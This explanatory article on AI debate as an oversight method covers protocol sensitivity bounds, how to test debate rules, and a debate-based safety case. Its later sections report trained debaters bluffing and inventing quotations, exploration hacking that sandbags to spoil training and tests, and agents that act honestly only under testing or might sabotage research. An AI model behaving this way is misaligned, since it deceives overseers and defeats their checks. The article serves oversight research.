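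Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, are correct and support her. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support her, so at least 17 of the 66 don't meet that description. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance of catching a lie, slightly more than 1/4.

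If she claims the support of only 50 papers, one false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers Alice says support her, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

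In this example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance of finding a false claim. The general definition also covers breakdowns in which some subclaims matter more than others. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Here, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Mathematicians call this quantity *fractional block sensitivity*, and it measures the same thing as ρ in prover-estimator debate.

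Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, her false subclaims must together be enough to change the conclusion, so their weights sum to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims sum to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, even if neither he nor Alice knows which ones are false.

#### How many runs it takes

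Bob has to pick a false subclaim in every round. If ρ is 4, his chance of doing so is at least 1/4 with one level of subclaims, 1/16 with two and 1/64 with three. An honest Alice with a stable breakdown wins every time, so the designer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once.

| Levels | Chance of catching a wrong answer in one run | Runs for 95% confidence | Subclaims at the bottom if each claim splits into 99 |
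|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 766 | 96,059,601 |

At three levels, a person judges 191 subclaims instead of 970,299. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the same argument, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 subclaims.

These figures assume that the human judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of the 191 runs about 85% of the time, so the designer would have to count her losses instead of rejecting her after one. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs. If the judge also accepts 1% of false subclaims, a lying Alice would lose at least 2.5% or so. Telling those rates apart reliably takes many more than 191 runs.

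Li and colleagues' protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each question separately, not just the average over many. And Bob can use the same method whatever Alice does, because he only needs to understand how her subclaims fit together. When a stable breakdown exists and Alice can answer its subclaims, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it on language models.

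### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do much better under the same assumptions. They imagine a checker that can see the whole tree of subclaims, get help from an honest Bob and ask Alice anything. It lacks only the truth about the subclaims at the bottom, which it has to get by asking a human.

Suppose the checker asks for *m* human judgments. It will be more likely to ask for some than others, so an adversary can put the errors where it is least likely to look. Li and colleagues prove that if the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels, some set of errors changes the final conclusion but has at most an *m*/ρ^d chance of affecting anything the checker looks at. With three levels and a ρ of 4, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments. The protocol uses 191, about three times as many,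 and better rules cannot make that gap grow faster than the resources the debate requires.

The same reasoning explains why no protocol can handle the 50-paper argument. Asking a human about ten of the 50 papers leaves at least one paper with at most a 20% chance of being included, and the error could be in that paper.

The proof assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Computer scientists have found much stronger protocols for problems where the checker can look inside the program that gives the verdicts. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with a person, though they leave open whether some weaker form of access would help. The proof also requires the subclaims at the bottom to be different from one another, because if they were all versions of the same question, a single verdict would settle them all.

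### True claims with no stable breakdown

A mathematical proof with 99 essential steps has a sensitivity of 99, because an error in any one step ruins the conclusion. Under a sensitivity limit of 4, Li and colleagues' rules make Alice lose at once if she offers this proof, even if her claim is true. Raising the limit to 99 would allow the proof, but Bob's chance of catching a lie would fall to 1/99 per level, which is no better than picking a step at random.

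Prover-estimator debate also rejects fragile claims, because Bob can defeat them with probabilities that are only slightly too low. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable breakdown from a false one. Alice needs only one stable breakdown, and training should reward her for finding one if one exists.

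If no breakdown stays within the sensitivity limit, the rules can reward exaggeration. Suppose that 60 of the 99 papers support Alice, so her conclusion is true. If she reports 60, she loses, because the sensitivity is 5.5 and the limit is 4. If she claims 66 instead, she stays within the limit, and a random check finds one of the six false claims only 9% of the time. She would survive all eleven runs of a one-level debate about 35% of the time. The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy doesn't apply here, because it requires a breakdown within the limit.

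A designer could raise the limit to 6, which would allow the truthful count of 60. With three levels, the number of runs needed for 95% confidence would then rise from 191 to 646. The designer could also let Alice decline to defend an answer and give her a small reward for declining, as long as it is more than she could expect from exaggerating. This would extend the right to say "I don't know" to Alice, but too large a reward would teach her to decline whenever a question is hard.

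How much this matters depends on how many important claims are fragile. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough for this kind of checking. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a more optimistic view of science and law, where conclusions usually rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence and an argument that collapses after one small error deserves suspicion. For mathematics, it suggests that the debaters write proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and debate only the less exact claims. That would cover the 99-step proof, but not a fragile argument about the physical world, such as a safety case for a bridge that needs all 99 of its bolts to hold.

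## Testing the rules before relying on them

Proofs about debate assume ideal debaters and a judge who gets the last step right. Anyone who has to approve a set of rules also needs to know how they work with the actual judge and with debaters who are trying to evade. They can find out by testing the rules on the same set of questions:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the judge cannot settle alone.
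2. Give one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and instruct or train the second to evade.
3. Run every question with no special rules, with narrowing alone, with cross-examination alone, with forced answers alone, and with all three.
4. Record who wins, whether the debaters answer each other's questions and how much work the judge does.
5. Compare the versions and drop any rule that costs more than it adds.

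### Choosing the questions

A judge who already knows the answer will get it right under any rules. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a harder set of questions, GPQA, written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Others in the question writer's field can answer them, but people from a different science struggle even with tens of minutes and a search engine.

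Another option is to hide a text from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did with science-fiction stories. But the honest debater can then win by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that in earlier experiments, debate helped less when judges could see the text. Testing with hidden texts may therefore make the rules look better than they would on a physics puzzle, where the judge can see everything and still not understand it.

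Answer keys also contain mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the researchers abandoned three sets of programming and mathematics questions because the answers were unreliable, and that their models had already mastered several others. An expert should check the key before the debates begin. If the approver corrects the key only on questions the honest debater lost, the rules will look better than they are.

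The judge should give an answer and a confidence level before reading the debate, as Carro and colleagues' participants did. This distinguishes what the judge already knew from what they learned in the debate. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing carried over from an earlier one. An approver with fewer people can have each person judge several debates, but never two on the same question. AI judges are cheaper but a poor substitute if people will judge the real debates, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models.

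### Removing one part at a time

Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then argued their positions. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In other versions, the researchers removed the later speeches, the critic, or everything except the answer. They kept the proposed answer the same in every version, so that no version could benefit from a lucky answer.

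In three of the five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over letting the proposer argue alone. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. An approver who tested only the full debate might have credited those speeches with a gain that came from the critic's opening. In the other two pairs, debate had no measurable effect. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often failed to check the critic's claims. None of these debates used narrowing, saved copies or forced answers, so the results don't show whether those rules help.

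The gain also depended on the judge. For one pair, simpler instructions to the judge cut it from 14 points to about 7, and a stronger judge cut it to about 3, mainly because the judge did better without a critic. The approver should therefore test with the judge and instructions that the real debates will use, and repeat the test if either changes. A gullible judge can also distort the comparison. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that sided with a lone speaker about 90% of the time, and almost any rule would look good against that baseline.

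Extra text can also raise accuracy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this by letting the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but worse on formal proofs. A fair test of a rule should give the debaters the same space with and without it.

### What to record

The approver needs five figures for each version:

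- *Judge accuracy* is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.
- *Questions answered* is the share of the debaters' questions that get a relevant answer, an honest probability or a valid objection to the wording.
- *Successful evasions* is the share of all debates that the dishonest debater wins after dodging a question without the judge noticing.
- *False contradictions* is the share of debates in which the judge or the system wrongly finds that the truthful debater has contradicted itself.
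- *Judge effort* is the number of minutes the judge spends and words the judge reads per debate.

Two reviewers who know the subject should decide which replies are dodges, without seeing the verdict. They should also count successful dodges as a share of all debates. Suppose a rule cuts the number of debates with a dodge from 100 to 10. The dishonest debater won 40 of the 100 before the rule and wins 8 of the 10 under it. Dodging succeeds 80% of the time under the rule instead of 40%, but the honest side loses 8 debates to it instead of 40.

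Accuracy can mislead when the judge accepts or rejects a single proposed answer. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 80% accurate without reading anything. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who is guessing. Accuracy is enough when every debate is between one right answer and one wrong one, presented in random order.

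The approver should also save every original reply. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges debated in pairs, and one small model's accuracy appeared to rise by 32 points after it debated a stronger one. But the program had counted every unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A, and it hadn't saved the original replies. Nobody can tell how much of the gain was real without rerunning the experiment. A test of forced answers would have the same problem if the program recorded unreadable replies as "no", because they would be counted as answers and raise the share of questions answered.

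### How failures appear in the figures

No single figure is enough to identify a bad rule, but certain combinations suggest what has gone wrong.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More questions answered, same accuracy | The answers are empty, or the questions don't matter | Whether the judge's reasons mention the answers |
| Fewer successful evasions, same accuracy | The dishonest debater has found another way to win | Whether lost debates contain errors that the honest debater couldn't locate |
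| Higher accuracy, more false contradictions | The rule catches liars but also punishes truthful debaters | Which questions made truthful copies disagree |
| Higher accuracy, same number of successful evasions | Something other than the rule's effect on evasion is helping | Whether this version gave the judge more text or time |
| Less judge effort, lower accuracy | The judge no longer sees enough context | Whether judges misread terms from earlier rounds |

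An increase in false contradictions is easy to overlook when accuracy also improves. Training on these verdicts could teach a truthful debater to give vague answers, and the gain in accuracy might then disappear.

### How many debates to run

Suppose judges are right 75% of the time without a rule, and the approver wants to detect a rise to 85%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the number of debates needed for each version is about

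*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With accuracies of 0.75 and 0.85, this gives 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 debates per version. Five versions need 1,250 debates, which would take judges more than 200 hours at ten minutes per debate.

Smaller gains take many more debates to detect, about 1,100 per version for a rise from 75% to 80%. Errors in the answer key also increase the number needed. If 5% of the key is wrong, a real rise from 75% to 85% looks like a rise from 72.5% to 81.5%, and detecting it takes about 340 debates per version.

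Testing every version on the same questions can reduce the number needed, because the approver can ignore questions on which the verdict stays the same. If a rule changes 15% of verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 155 questions are enough. But the 250 debates can't be ten on each of 25 questions, because a rule that happens to suit those 25 may not suit others.

Each of the four comparisons with the version that has no rules could produce a false success by chance. If none of the rules works, the probability that at least one seems to is up to about 19%. Testing each comparison at the 1.25% significance level brings this back to 5%, but raises the number of debates needed to about 355 per version.

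A report of "no difference" should also include the largest difference the test can't rule out. Elasky and colleagues used nearly 1,000 programming problems, and for the two pairs without a measurable gain, they could rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. Similarly, if the approver sees no false contradictions in 250 debates, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

### Reading a decision from the results

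All the figures in this table are invented. They are rounded, and each version has 250 debates.

| Version (invented results) | Judge accuracy | Questions answered | Successful evasions | False contradictions | Judge minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75% | 48% | 16% | 1% | 14 |
| Narrowing | 82% | 66% | 9% | 2% | 10 |
| Cross-examination | 77% | 55% | 13% | 4% | 15 |
| Forced answers | 75% | 94% | 14% | 3% | 17 |
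| All three | 86% | 95% | 4% | 9% | 13 |
| Narrowing and cross-examination | 86% | 74% | 5% | 4% | 11 |

The approver starts with the first five versions. All three rules together raise accuracy by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Forced answers alone nearly double the share of questions answered but leave accuracy at 75%, which suggests that the dishonest debater is giving empty answers. The approver therefore adds a sixth version that uses only the other two rules.

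Accuracy stays at 86%, false contradictions fall from 9% to 4%, and the judge saves two minutes. The approver should prefer this version to the one with all three rules, although the true difference in accuracy could be about 6 points in either direction. If the forced-answer rule required a yes or no, it might still be worth testing a version that lets debaters give a probability or name a fault in the question.

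The case for cross-examination is weaker. Adding it to narrowing raises accuracy from 82% to 86%, but that difference could be due to chance. It also takes a minute longer and produces some false contradictions. The approver needs results from more debates to decide whether to keep it. None of the six versions meets OpenAI's standard of 90% accuracy within ten minutes.

### Instructed cheats and trained ones

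A language model that has only been told to evade may not be very good at it. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind and instructed some of them to mislead the judge, an instruction they call "a relatively mild stress test". Before training, one debater wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", and critics often missed blatant errors. But critics trained against a weakened judge learned to bluff and invent quotations from their opponents. Rules that work against a model told to evade could still fail against one that has learned what the judge overlooks.

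Training a debater that starts with such an instruction doesn't necessarily produce a skilled evader. In the same experiments, debaters told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, apparently because this was an easier way to win. The approver should therefore fix the wrong answer that the evader must defend and reward it for winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned debaters a side in this way and measured their skill by how often they beat versions saved at other points in training. To check that training has made the test harder, an approver can see whether the trained evader beats the same honest debater more often than the instructed one does.

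Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, a method that needs no training. It generates many replies and selects the ones the judge prefers. On programming problems, selecting proposals this way made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. To test a forced-answer rule, the approver could generate ten evasive replies to each question and use the one that works best on the judge. If the dishonest debater wins more often with ten replies to choose from than with one, a trained debater would probably learn to exploit the same weakness.

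This method can be expensive. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per problem to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The method can also miss tricks that a debater would learn by practising on many different questions.

### What a good result can support

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their argument needs four claims:

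1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers.
3. The agent does not become significantly less honest in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Testing the rules mainly supports the second claim. It can show whether judges favour correct answers, and whether a debater can win by changing a word's meaning between subclaims, a trick that Buhl and colleagues worry about.

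Overall accuracy is not enough because it doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which affect training differently. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. But suppose an 85% average consists of 95% accuracy on four-fifths of the questions and 45% on the rest. On that fifth, the wrong answer wins more often than the right one, so training will teach the agent to give the wrong answer. The approver should therefore report accuracy for each kind of question and repeat some debates with different judges to see whether they make the same mistakes.

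Even then, judges who do well on questions with known answers may do worse on questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues also say that it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable. If a model imitates human judges during training, the developer needs separate evidence that it does so accurately.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. This could also spoil the test, because an evader that dodges badly on purpose would make weak rules look strong. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for this by training the opponent further while keeping the agent unchanged. If the agent's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. They don't yet know a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

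A one-off test can't establish the third claim either, since an agent may behave honestly in testing but not in use. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating the agent's answers and actions after release and to retrain it on the verdicts.

The fourth claim depends on what the agent can do. If it takes 2,000 actions before the company resets it and 0.5% are wrong, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that each could be as harmful as possible. The company has a wide margin if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but if it takes five, the agent is unsafe at that error rate, however well the debate rules did in the test. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few errors do little damage, and even there they call the argument "not that strong with current techniques".
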